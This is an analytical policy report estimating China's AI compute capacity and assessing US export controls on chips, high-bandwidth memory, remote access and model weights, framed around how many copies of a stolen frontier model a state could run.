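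The smuggling estimate changes with each new discovery. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news broke of a plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a higher median of 660,000 through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and calls this about a third of China's total. Using 660,000 in the table and leaving out rented chips gives a total of 2 million, which matches that share, so the two estimates seem to differ mainly on smuggling. Trade records also suggest a large flow, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

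The estimate for rented chips is even less certain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e, because cloud companies don't publish the amount. The 9 million figure is an upper bound rather than a likely value.

A second article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, starts from the work China's chips do. It estimates that chatbots, business software, surveillance and other uses keep 237,000 H100e running at any moment. If chips assigned to inference are busy 55% of the time, China needs about 431,000 H100e for inference, plus 128,000 for training. The article then assumes that only 20% of the whole fleet is working at once, since many chips are in transit, newly installed or in reserve. This again gives a total of 2.8 million H100e.

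That agreement offers limited reassurance, because the 20% comes from conversations and common estimates. At 10% the result would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. A Chinese government speech, cited in a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's first article, provides a rough check on the number of chips inside China. The speech put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials counted at 16-bit precision, at which an H100 reaches about one petaflop, that is 1.6 million H100e, fairly close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million.

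These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI in 2026. These cards fall just under the export limits, and ChinaTalk's table doesn't include them.

### How large is the American lead?

Heim put the American lead in computing capacity at roughly tenfold in 2025, and 80,000 Hours put it at roughly 16-fold by late 2026. The two figures probably measure different things, so they don't show that the lead grew by 60%. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes the 16-fold figure to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute.

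Heffernan writes for a market-news site, a weak source for the attribution, but figures in the 80,000 Hours piece support it. The piece cites an Institute for Progress estimate that copying American models through distillation closes about half of the quality gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. A fourfold gain is two doublings and a 16-fold gap is four, so the gain closes half the gap if progress depends on the number of doublings. The 16-fold figure and this estimate therefore probably come from the same analysis of how computing power improves models. If so, 16 is the wrong number for comparing how many copies each country can run.

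The US lead is smaller by broader measures. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week* cites an Epoch AI analysis showing that about 72% of new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States and less than 10% to China, a ratio of more than seven to one. In *America and China*, a November 2026 Freedom Frequency essay, Dan Wang also puts the lead at roughly seven times.

Rented chips account for part of the disagreement. ChinaTalk cites a world total of 20 million H100e. If the United States has 72% of that, or 14.4 million, it has eight times as much as China has on its own soil, but only about five times as much as China can use. (The second ratio counts twice any chips that Chinese companies rent in the United States.)

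But the American lead seems to be growing. The American share of new computing power was 60% to 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

The gap between the largest individual sites is even wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate from satellite images that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This gap matters less for inference, which operators can spread over many sites.

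### The controls and their gaps, 2022 to 2025

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both how fast they process data and how fast they exchange it with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which processed data about as fast as the banned A100 and H100 but exchanged it more slowly. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by replacing the limit on exchange speed with one on performance density, which is processing power relative to chip size.

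Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s during the year between the two rules, according to ChinaTalk. Those H800s alone could run nearly 6 million copies of DeepSeek-V3 at the 51 copies per chip that DeepSeek achieved. DeepSeek's whole service in February 2025 used less than 2% of those H800s.

An even larger failure came to light at TSMC in 2024. Huawei couldn't legally have its AI chips made there, so it ordered through another Chinese company. Heim writes in a RAND commentary that TSMC made about 3 million dies (the pieces of silicon that go into chips) this way. He blames a lack of basic checks on the customer, and estimates that the dies gave China as much computing power as about a million export-controlled chips.

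These dies may account for most of the 904,000 H100e that the table lists under Chinese companies. Huawei supplied about 700,000 of that total, with 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the newer 910C. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two of the same kind, so these chips contain about 1.9 million dies, fewer than TSMC made. TSMC could therefore have made them all, although Chinese factories undoubtedly made some.

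Huawei can't get future chips through the same gap because it now has to rely on Chinese factories. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates Chinese production of AI chips at 1% to 4% of American production in 2025 and 1% to 2% in 2026.

### The H200 in 2026

In January 2026 the United States loosened its controls on selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for these sales, but it began to review applications case by case. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, and nine times the maximum that the rules normally allow.

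Under the conditions Financial Express (2026) lists, exports couldn't reduce the supply to American customers, and shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. Chinese buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The US government also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

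Beijing blocked H200 imports almost at once. *Nvidia suppliers halt H200 output after China blocks chip shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese customs stopped the chips in January, when Nvidia was expecting more than a million orders. Nvidia's suppliers then paused production of H200 parts.

American officials kept approving licences. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records from BIS showing that companies had applied to sell 3.4 million chips and received approval for more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. AMD, its main American rival, could sell another 75,000 each to subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. Alibaba and Tencent both received approvals even though the US Department of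 War lists them as Chinese military companies. The records, dated 11 May, mark the chips "Approved, not shipped", so these chips can't be counted in China's stock.

About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing hadn't approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In July, officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. Beijing was therefore discouraging the use of H200s for inference, which a stolen model would need on a large scale.

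The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That total covers all Hopper chips, not just the H200. At an assumed $30,000 each, it comes to about 80,000 chips, far fewer than the 600,000 in the anonymous estimate of the stockpile. Nvidia may have sold the rest in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or the estimate may be too high.

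On 17 November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but did not explain why. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had already refused most deliveries. The halt therefore ended a supply that was already small. It remained unsettled what would happen to the chips in Hong Kong.

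### Rented chips and the November rule

A day before Nvidia's announcement, BIS released a rule that could have a larger effect. Until then, Chinese companies that couldn't buy advanced Nvidia chips could usually rent them abroad, most often in Malaysia or Singapore. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the centre gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts this threshold at 758 H100s or H200s, or four racks of Nvidia's GB300.

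Sellers also have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the centre won't say, BIS will generally presume that the seller knows about the Chinese customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers have 90 days from when the rule takes effect to get a licence. With publication scheduled for 19 November, that gives them until mid-February 2027. The rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report their shipments. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

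If Chinese companies lost all their rented chips, their total would fall by about 36%, from 2.8 million H100e to 1.8 million. The actual drop will probably be smaller, because BIS can grant licences, the wording doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, and companies that recommend products or videos can apply for an exemption.

The rule might also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill to extend its authority, apparently because it thought it needed one. Still, Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, says in The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

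A small fleet of three GB300 racks falls below the threshold but could run about 26,000 coding agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the earlier estimate of 120 agents per chip. That is more than enough for espionage or a search for software flaws.

Rented chips are also poorly suited to running stolen weights in secret, because the user has to put the weights in a building that someone else owns. That owner often has American suppliers and operates under a government that wants good relations with Washington. So even without the rule, the 1.8 million H100e inside China may be the more relevant figure for a state hiding a theft.

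### What 600,000 H200s would add

The H200 has the same peak processing speed as the H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile equals about 600,000 H100e. Adding it would raise the total China can use by about 21% and the amount inside China by a third.

The earlier estimates of copies per chip give a wide range for the number of extra copies.

| Model and use | Copies per chip | Copies on 600,000 H200s |
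|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, long coding sessions | about 3.6 | 2.2 million |
| Closed model (guess), ordinary conversations | 4 to 38 | 2.4 million to 23 million |
| DeepSeek-V3, ordinary conversations | 51 | 31 million |

The last two rows may be somewhat low because they use estimates for the H800, which processes data as fast as the H200 but has less memory. The first row might also be low, because it relies on a test where the H200 did especially badly. IFP estimates that inference in a cluster of H200s costs one to five times as much as on the newest American chips, depending on the work, a much smaller disadvantage than Nvidia's marketing implies.

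The increase is larger relative to the chips China uses for inference. ChinaTalk's analysis of demand implies that China assigned about 431,000 H100e to inference, so 600,000 more would multiply that capacity by 2.4. The additional chips would need about 840 megawatts of power at the 1.4 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, almost three times what Cottier and Bye estimate Huawei's Inner Mongolian campus can supply to AI equipment.

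### Washington's limits and Beijing's

Export controls account for only part of the American lead, since Chinese companies also spend less on chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies did in 2025. It tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60% more than it would without the controls.

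If Chinese companies would have spent the same amount anyway, the higher price leaves them with 1/1.6, or about 63%, of the chips they would otherwise have had. This is an estimate of *r*, the thief's fleet as a fraction of what it would have been without controls, in the earlier toy calculation. It is probably too high, because companies can't always find sellers for the chips they want to buy. By October, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker, legal Nvidia card for over $35 billion, mainly for inference. The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* reports that Nvidia might deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers had asked for.

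Licence applications give another rough estimate. If China had received all 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell, and each was worth one H100, its total would have been 6.2 million H100e. The actual 2.8 million is 45% of that. The true fraction could be higher, because companies may have inflated some applications in the hope of a partial approval, or lower, because the applications didn't cover the newer chips that Chinese companies would have bought in a free market. Losing all the rented chips would reduce the fraction to 29%.

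With *r* between about 0.3 and 0.6, the controls would remove a large part, but less than nine tenths, of the value a thief could get from any use whose value grows in proportion to the number of copies. The controls also raise prices. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s sold for more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) in mainland China by the end of October, three times its price a year earlier. Beijing's restrictions contributed to that increase, since 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong.

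American controls have most clearly stopped China from openly buying the newest chips and from making many good ones itself. During 2026, Beijing's import policy did more than American licensing to keep out the H200s that Washington had approved. The policy was meant to protect Chinese chipmakers and reduce dependence on the United States, but those aims might seem less important if China had a stolen frontier model and too few chips to run it. Beijing could then let in whatever chips were still in Hong Kong. If Washington enforces the November rule, though, Beijing has no comparably quick way to replace the roughly one million H100e that Chinese companies rent abroad.

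## Can controls on memory limit how much AI a country can run?

Controls on memory can limit inference more directly than controls on processing speed, because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory while a model generates text. By late 2026, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor, was restricting how many AI chips Chinese companies could make. But China had already imported a huge amount of HBM inside finished Nvidia chips, and a Chinese company was about to start making a modern version of HBM.

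### The H20

The US export controls of October 2023 didn't cover memory, so Nvidia could design the H20 for the Chinese market with little processing power and a lot of fast memory. According to Venkat Somala's *Ban the H20* (2025), the H20 has 96 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, while the H100, which China couldn't legally buy, has 80 GB and 3.4 terabytes a second. Somala, who previously worked for the US House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that the H20's peak output is 20% higher than the H100's and that, with few users, its delay between tokens is 25% shorter.

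The 1.5 million H20s that China bought have as much memory bandwidth as about 1.8 million H100s, but only as much processing speed as 224,000.

Neither number is right for a complete service, which must also read prompts, and reading speed depends mainly on processing power. DeepSeek's service in February 2025 used about 95 nodes of H800s to read prompts and 131 to write responses. An H20 has about 15% of an H800's processing power, so reading the same text would take about 640 nodes of H20s. Writing would take only about 112 if its speed rises in proportion to memory bandwidth. The service would therefore need about 750 nodes instead of 227, so an H20 does roughly 30% of an H800's work. H20s are worth more to an operator that also has faster chips, because the faster chips can read while the H20s write.

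On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips, or a combination of the two. According to Nvidia (2025), the government was worried that the chips might end up in a supercomputer. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected the requirement to cost it $5.5 billion, and that it also covered AMD's MI308.

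The government reversed its decision within about three months, agreeing in July to grant licences for the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited the White House. According to The Indian Express, vetted Chinese companies could still legally buy the chip in November 2026. By then, however, Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed chips of that generation to China.

The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales limits memory bandwidth. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), offers case-by-case review only for chips with a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB a second and processing power below a separate limit. BIS presumes it will refuse applications for anything faster. The total includes cheaper memory, such as the kind used in graphics cards, so a designer can't avoid the bandwidth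 limit by replacing HBM with another type of memory.

But this ceiling is more than 60% above the H20's bandwidth, and the rule doesn't limit how much memory a chip can have. It also doesn't affect chips that need no licence, such as the weaker Nvidia cards that Chinese companies ordered by the million in 2026.

### Does a shift to inference favour China?

Somala argued in 2025 that China's position would improve as inference became more important relative to training, partly because old chips remain useful for inference much longer than for training. Processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown only 1.6-fold. A two-year-old chip therefore has a third of the processing speed of a new one but 63% of its bandwidth. This fits his estimate that a chip one generation old might deliver 60% to 70% of the newest generation's inference performance.

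Later tests suggest that this estimate overstates how well older chips run large models. In the AA-AgentPerf results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, each chip in a GB300 rack served about 33 times as many coding agents as an H200, although its memory bandwidth is less than twice as high. The newer chip also has twice the memory, handles four-bit numbers directly and is closely linked to 71 others. Coding agents reread long texts, and Somala expected older chips to compare best with newer ones on that kind of work. Other estimates, such as IFP's, put the H200's relative performance much higher.

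Somala also expected inference to use idle chips. During the "Hundred Model War" of 2023, many Chinese companies bought chips to train models but later gave up. An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, observed that many supposed clusters of 10,000 chips were unconnected chips in different places. Such chips are poor for training but can run many separate copies of a model. They are less suitable for the largest mixture-of-experts models, which need many linked chips to run efficiently.

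The third part of the argument is about efficiency. Somala supposes that export controls leave China with a fifteenth of America's hardware, but that Chinese models are 30 times as efficient:

$$\frac{\text{China's inference}}{\text{America's inference}} = \frac{\text{efficiency advantage}}{\text{hardware deficit}} = \frac{30}{15} = 2$$

China would then be able to run twice as much inference as the United States. The 30 is based on the public prices of DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1, which were $2.19 and $60 per million output tokens, a ratio of about 27. But prices include profit. If 70% of OpenAI's price was profit and DeepSeek sold at cost, o1 would have been only about eight times as expensive to run, and China's inference capacity would be about half of America's. The comparison also sets one unusually cheap Chinese model against one of the most expensive American ones, so it is weak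 evidence of how efficient either country is as a whole.

Even a real thirtyfold advantage in efficiency might not last. DeepSeek published its methods and much of its serving software, so American companies can use them too. If they match DeepSeek's efficiency, China would again have a fifteenth of America's capacity. Somala points out that Chinese companies could preserve the advantage for longer by keeping future improvements secret.

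The calculation applies even less to stolen models. R1 takes little computing to run largely because of its design. Someone who stole o1 would get o1's design, so they would need about as much computing to run it as OpenAI does.

### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Chinese chips are closer to Nvidia's in memory than in processing. Chris McGuire, a former US official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's plans for 2027 and expected Nvidia's chip to have 26 times the processing power but only four to eight times the memory bandwidth.

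*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) estimates how many Huawei Ascend chips it takes to match one Nvidia GB300 on different measures.

| Measure | Ascend chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | About 2 |
| Processing power, and speed of running models | 3 to 5 |
| Speed of training frontier models | 8 to 10 |

These ratios come mostly from a model of the hardware rather than direct tests. They roughly agree with a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that the company's 16,000 Huawei chips were worth about 4,000 of Nvidia's latest generation.

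Cunningham's own figures suggest a slightly larger gap. He estimates that 16,000 Ascend chips could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. A 72-chip GB300 rack processed 79 billion tokens a day in a public test, or 1.1 billion per chip. One GB300 therefore matches 3.7 to 5.7 Ascends, though the test used settings that favoured Nvidia.

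Huawei's newest design, the Ascend 950DT, uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, according to Cunningham's model. The older Ascend 910C uses about three times as much. With the 950DT, China could therefore make up for weaker chips by using more of them, without needing much more electricity. But every extra chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is harder for China to get than electricity.

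### Why HBM is scarce

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ordinary computer memory (DRAM) built in stacks, with several stacks placed right beside the processor. Each stack contains eight or 12 memory dies connected by tiny vertical wires called through-silicon vias, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule*. Thousands of short connections let the processor fetch far more data each second than it could from memory elsewhere on the circuit board.

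Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026), a Reuters report, gives South Korea's SK Hynix 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and America's Micron 18%. A Chinese company that can make processors but can't buy HBM from any of them has to find a Chinese supplier, buy smuggled memory or use up old stock.

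The United States restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applies to memory with a "memory bandwidth density" above 2 GB a second per square millimetre:

$$\text{memory bandwidth density} = \frac{\text{bandwidth of the stack}}{\text{area of the stack}}$$

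Every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded this limit. For example, a stack that moves 960 GB a second and covers 110 square millimetres has a density of about 8.7 GB a second per square millimetre. BIS set the limit on density so that companies couldn't get round it by using more, smaller stacks. Memory just under the limit would have to cover at least 2,000 square millimetres to match the H20's bandwidth, more than twice the area of the largest processor dies. The rule also covers memory made in Korea, because the manufacturers use American technology.

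BIS also changed its definition of advanced DRAM. Chinese factories that make DRAM meeting this definition face tighter limits on buying equipment. The old definition depended on the size of the circuits, so a factory could avoid it by stacking memory instead of shrinking the circuits. The new one covers DRAM that stores more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, which includes HBM. A narrow exemption, *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, lets companies from the United States and certain allied countries export HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, subject to further conditions.

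The 2024 rule doesn't apply to HBM that is already packaged with a processor. Those chips fall under other rules, which at the time restricted them based on processing power, so the H20 remained legal to export to China until April 2025. At 96 GB each, 1.5 million H20s brought about 144 million GB of HBM into China, as much as 1.1 million of Huawei's 910C chips contain. The 160 H800s in the earlier example of a small installation contain less than a ten-thousandth of that.

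### Old stock and new production

Chinese companies expected the December 2024 rule and stockpiled HBM that year, much of it from Samsung. Huawei's output gives an idea of how much foreign memory China obtained. ChinaTalk counts 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, which hold 128 GB each, and 600,000 of the older 910B, which hold about 64 GB each. Together they contain about 122 million GB, or about 7.6 million stacks of 16 GB each. No Chinese company was making HBM in large quantities, so nearly all of these stacks must have come from abroad, either before the rule or despite it.

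Chinese chipmakers were still short of HBM in October 2026. The Standard reports that they were seeking it through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times the normal price. Huawei and three Chinese rivals had raised the prices of their AI chips by 20% to 50%, partly because of the cost of memory.

CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is the best hope for a domestic supply of HBM. It has sent several Chinese chip designers samples of HBM3E, the type that accounted for most of the world's HBM revenue in mid-2026. In late October it expected to begin limited production within two months. About 70% of SK Hynix's HBM3E was usable, compared with 20% to 30% of CXMT's, so CXMT has to start making 2.3 to 3.5 times as much to get the same usable amount. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

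Stacking multiplies small mistakes, which helps explain the low yield. If each of *n* layers succeeds with probability *q*, and one failure ruins the stack, then

$$\text{yield} = q^{n}$$

With eight layers, a yield of 25% means that each layer succeeds about 84% of the time, and a yield of 70% means about 96%. This calculation leaves out other ways that dies can fail, but it suggests that CXMT could catch up quickly if it learned to bond the layers more reliably. Tom's Hardware likewise expected bonding, warping and slow assembly to limit Chinese production even if the memory dies were good enough.

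Reports of Chinese progress on HBM have often been premature. The earlier Tom's Hardware article reported mass production of HBM2, an older type, but the same outlet's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) says that no Chinese manufacturer can yet make any HBM in volume. CXMT had planned to introduce HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but had placed no orders for mass production when Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* appeared. In August, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities, but two months later Reuters described limited production as still to come.

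In March 2026, Huawei launched a card with 112 GB of HBM. Huawei designed the memory itself but hasn't said who makes it. A Chinese partner could be making the stacks, or they could be built from foreign parts.

A packaging plant in Shanghai could increase China's supply of stacked memory in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that the plant will cost $2.5 billion or more, is due to be completed by the end of 2026 and has a planned capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month. If a unit is a finished stack and an AI chip needs eight stacks, the plant could supply memory for at most 45,000 chips a year. If a unit is a whole wafer of memory dies, the plant could supply enough for about 700,000 chips, assuming 500 dies per wafer, eight dies per stack and a 25% yield. Wafers seem more likely, because it would be hard to recover the plant's cost by selling 360,000 stacks a year.

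That would be enough memory for more chips than the 600,000 Ascends that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026. If each chip did a quarter of a GB300's work, 700,000 of them could run about 21 million coding agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To reach that number, the plant would have to run at full capacity and Chinese factories would have to make enough processors. CXMT could probably supply the plant with enough memory dies. Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, citing a Korean newspaper, says CXMT is converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. That is about 60,000 wafers a month, based on the capacity Tom's Hardware gives for CXMT's three factories.

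### Using less memory, or slower memory

A developer short of memory can design a model with a smaller KV cache. In each of DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers, 128 "attention heads" compare the current token with earlier ones. In a standard design, each head would store two lists of about 128 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, the cache would grow by

$$2 \times 61 \times 128 \times 128 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4 \text{ MB per token}$$

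DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, stores one compressed list of 576 numbers per layer, which all the heads share. This takes 61 × 576 × 2 bytes, or about 70 kilobytes, a reduction of 98%. The saving is smaller compared with the many other models that already share some storage between heads.

The method takes more computation, because the chips have to work with the compressed list instead of reading the full ones. Somala accepts that it makes short and medium-length work depend more on processing speed, which increases the newest chips' advantage. A country that saves memory this way is therefore more exposed to limits on processing. Work on long texts still depends on memory, even with the smaller cache.

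Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, designed its LongCat 2.0 model to work with limited memory. It trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, each with less memory than an H800, and said that memory was the main bottleneck. The model uses only part of the earlier text at each step, and Meituan divided the training work among the chips in six ways. Cunningham places LongCat 2.0's performance near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and below the leading models, though the shortage of memory may not be the main reason it trails them.

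Lower precision saves memory without a new design, but the chips have to support the number format. The Ascend 910C can't directly process the eight-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses, so DeepSeek converts its models to eight-bit integers for that chip. A thief would have to make the same conversion to run an American model that uses that floating-point format on 910Cs.

An operator can also fit a large model in memory by linking more chips. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 Ascends, which together have about 49,000 GB of memory if they are 910Cs. The weights of DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take up less than 2% of that and leave the rest for caches. This requires extra networking equipment and floor space, and more power if the chips are older. Linking helps an operator that has many weak chips, but not a country that can't get enough HBM to make them.

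Chipmakers can also avoid HBM. Tom's Hardware reports that some inference chips use LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones, and that PieceMakers is trying to bond DRAM directly to the processor. CXMT already makes LPDDR5X in large quantities, but it is much slower than HBM. A typical 64-bit package of CXMT's fastest LPDDR5X moves about 85 GB a second, so matching the H20's bandwidth would take 47 packages. Slower memory can be good enough to run a few copies of a model, as in the KTransformers setup described earlier.

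## How did the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule control weights and chips together?

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, extended chip licensing to the whole world, and set security standards for foreign data centres that held controlled weights. Four months later, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

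### Which weights needed a licence

BIS added a new code for model weights, 4E091, to the US export control list. The code covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS used training computation as a rough measure of a model's ability, and expected models trained with that much computation to make dangerous activities significantly easier. The operation count included fine-tuning and other later training but not collecting and preparing data.

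An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. If training runs at 40% of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 90 days on about 32,000 H100s.

Open-weight models were exempt. BIS thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, and it knew of none above the threshold. A company could also train published weights further without a licence, provided the extra training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best open-weight model, whichever was higher. BIS also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, because nobody has a reason to steal a model when a better one is free. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models as open ones improved. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that exempting open-weight models left most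 weights outside the control.

BIS also claimed authority over weights trained abroad on chips subject to American export rules. It would normally approve licences for users based in the United States and 18 allied countries or territories, and refuse them for everyone else. Companies based in those places could store weights without a licence in most other countries if the data centre met the security conditions, but not in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

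### Limits on chips

For chips, BIS sorted countries into the same allied group, the embargoed group and everyone else. It measured chips by total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}$$

An H100 has a TPP of about 990 × 16, or 15,840, which makes it possible to convert the limits into numbers of chips.

| Buyer | Limit in TPP | Roughly how many H100s |
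|---|---|---|
| Companies based in the US or the 18 allies, for use there | None | No limit |
| Elsewhere, one buyer's small orders in a year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Elsewhere, a whole country from 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Elsewhere, one approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Elsewhere, one approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |
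| China, other embargoed countries and Macau | BIS would normally refuse | None |

A country could double its chip limit by making security promises to the US government. Chips bought by approved companies didn't count towards the national limit, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Three approved companies could therefore have brought nearly a million H100s into one country by 2027.

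Companies based in the allied group could apply for approval to build data centres in most of the world. Approved companies could put up to 25% of their AI computing power outside the group, with no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

### Security for stored weights

The detailed conditions are in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, a copy of the regulation in an online archive of AI policy. A data centre holding controlled weights had to meet FedRAMP High, a demanding US government security standard for cloud services, and pass an independent assessment every year. It needed round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response, and its server rooms couldn't have windows. The operator had to vet anyone with unescorted access and exclude people who had worked for the government,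 military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country.

Other conditions dealt with theft over a network. The operator had to keep the weights on machines that no other organisation used, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those machines. If a connection was fast enough to carry the weights out within six months, the operator could offer only a narrow interface through it, such as one that takes questions and returns answers.

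Copying a one-terabyte model out over six months takes about 63 kilobytes a second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection. A busy AI service sends out far more than that in normal use. In February 2025, DeepSeek's service wrote about 1.9 million tokens a second, or nearly 8 megabytes a second at four bytes per token. So a speed limit alone couldn't protect a large commercial service, which would also have to make sure that its output was text and not weights.

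### Why BIS put weights and chips in one rule

BIS mainly considered two ways to get a powerful model, training one or taking one. Training requires thousands of advanced chips, so limits on large purchases would make it harder. Chip limits alone would not have stopped someone from taking a copy of a model's weights, so BIS also wanted control over where companies stored them.

BIS was especially worried about weights because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. It warned that a terrorist group with a model's weights might gain "permanent access to the full range of capabilities of that model". This warning assumes that a group with few chips can still do great harm. That assumption fits the evidence on low-volume uses and counts against the strong form of the argument that scarce compute limits what thieves can do with stolen models.

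Another reason to combine the controls is that chip limits cap how many copies of leaked weights anyone can run, while security conditions make leaks less likely in the places where the chips go. This interpretation comes from outside BIS and applies to the rule a principle from Hendrycks and colleagues, that a country's power depends on both its models and its chips. BIS itself explained the limits in terms of training, and set the quotas for approved companies about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

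Limits designed to slow training still allow a lot of inference. The 50,000 H100s allowed under a country's basic limit could run between 200,000 and 1.9 million copies of a closed model, based on the earlier guess of 4 to 38 copies per chip. By comparison, Anthropic's most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents in August 2026. Even without a licence, one buyer could get 1,700 H100s each year, about ten times the number in the earlier example of a small installation for espionage and hacking.

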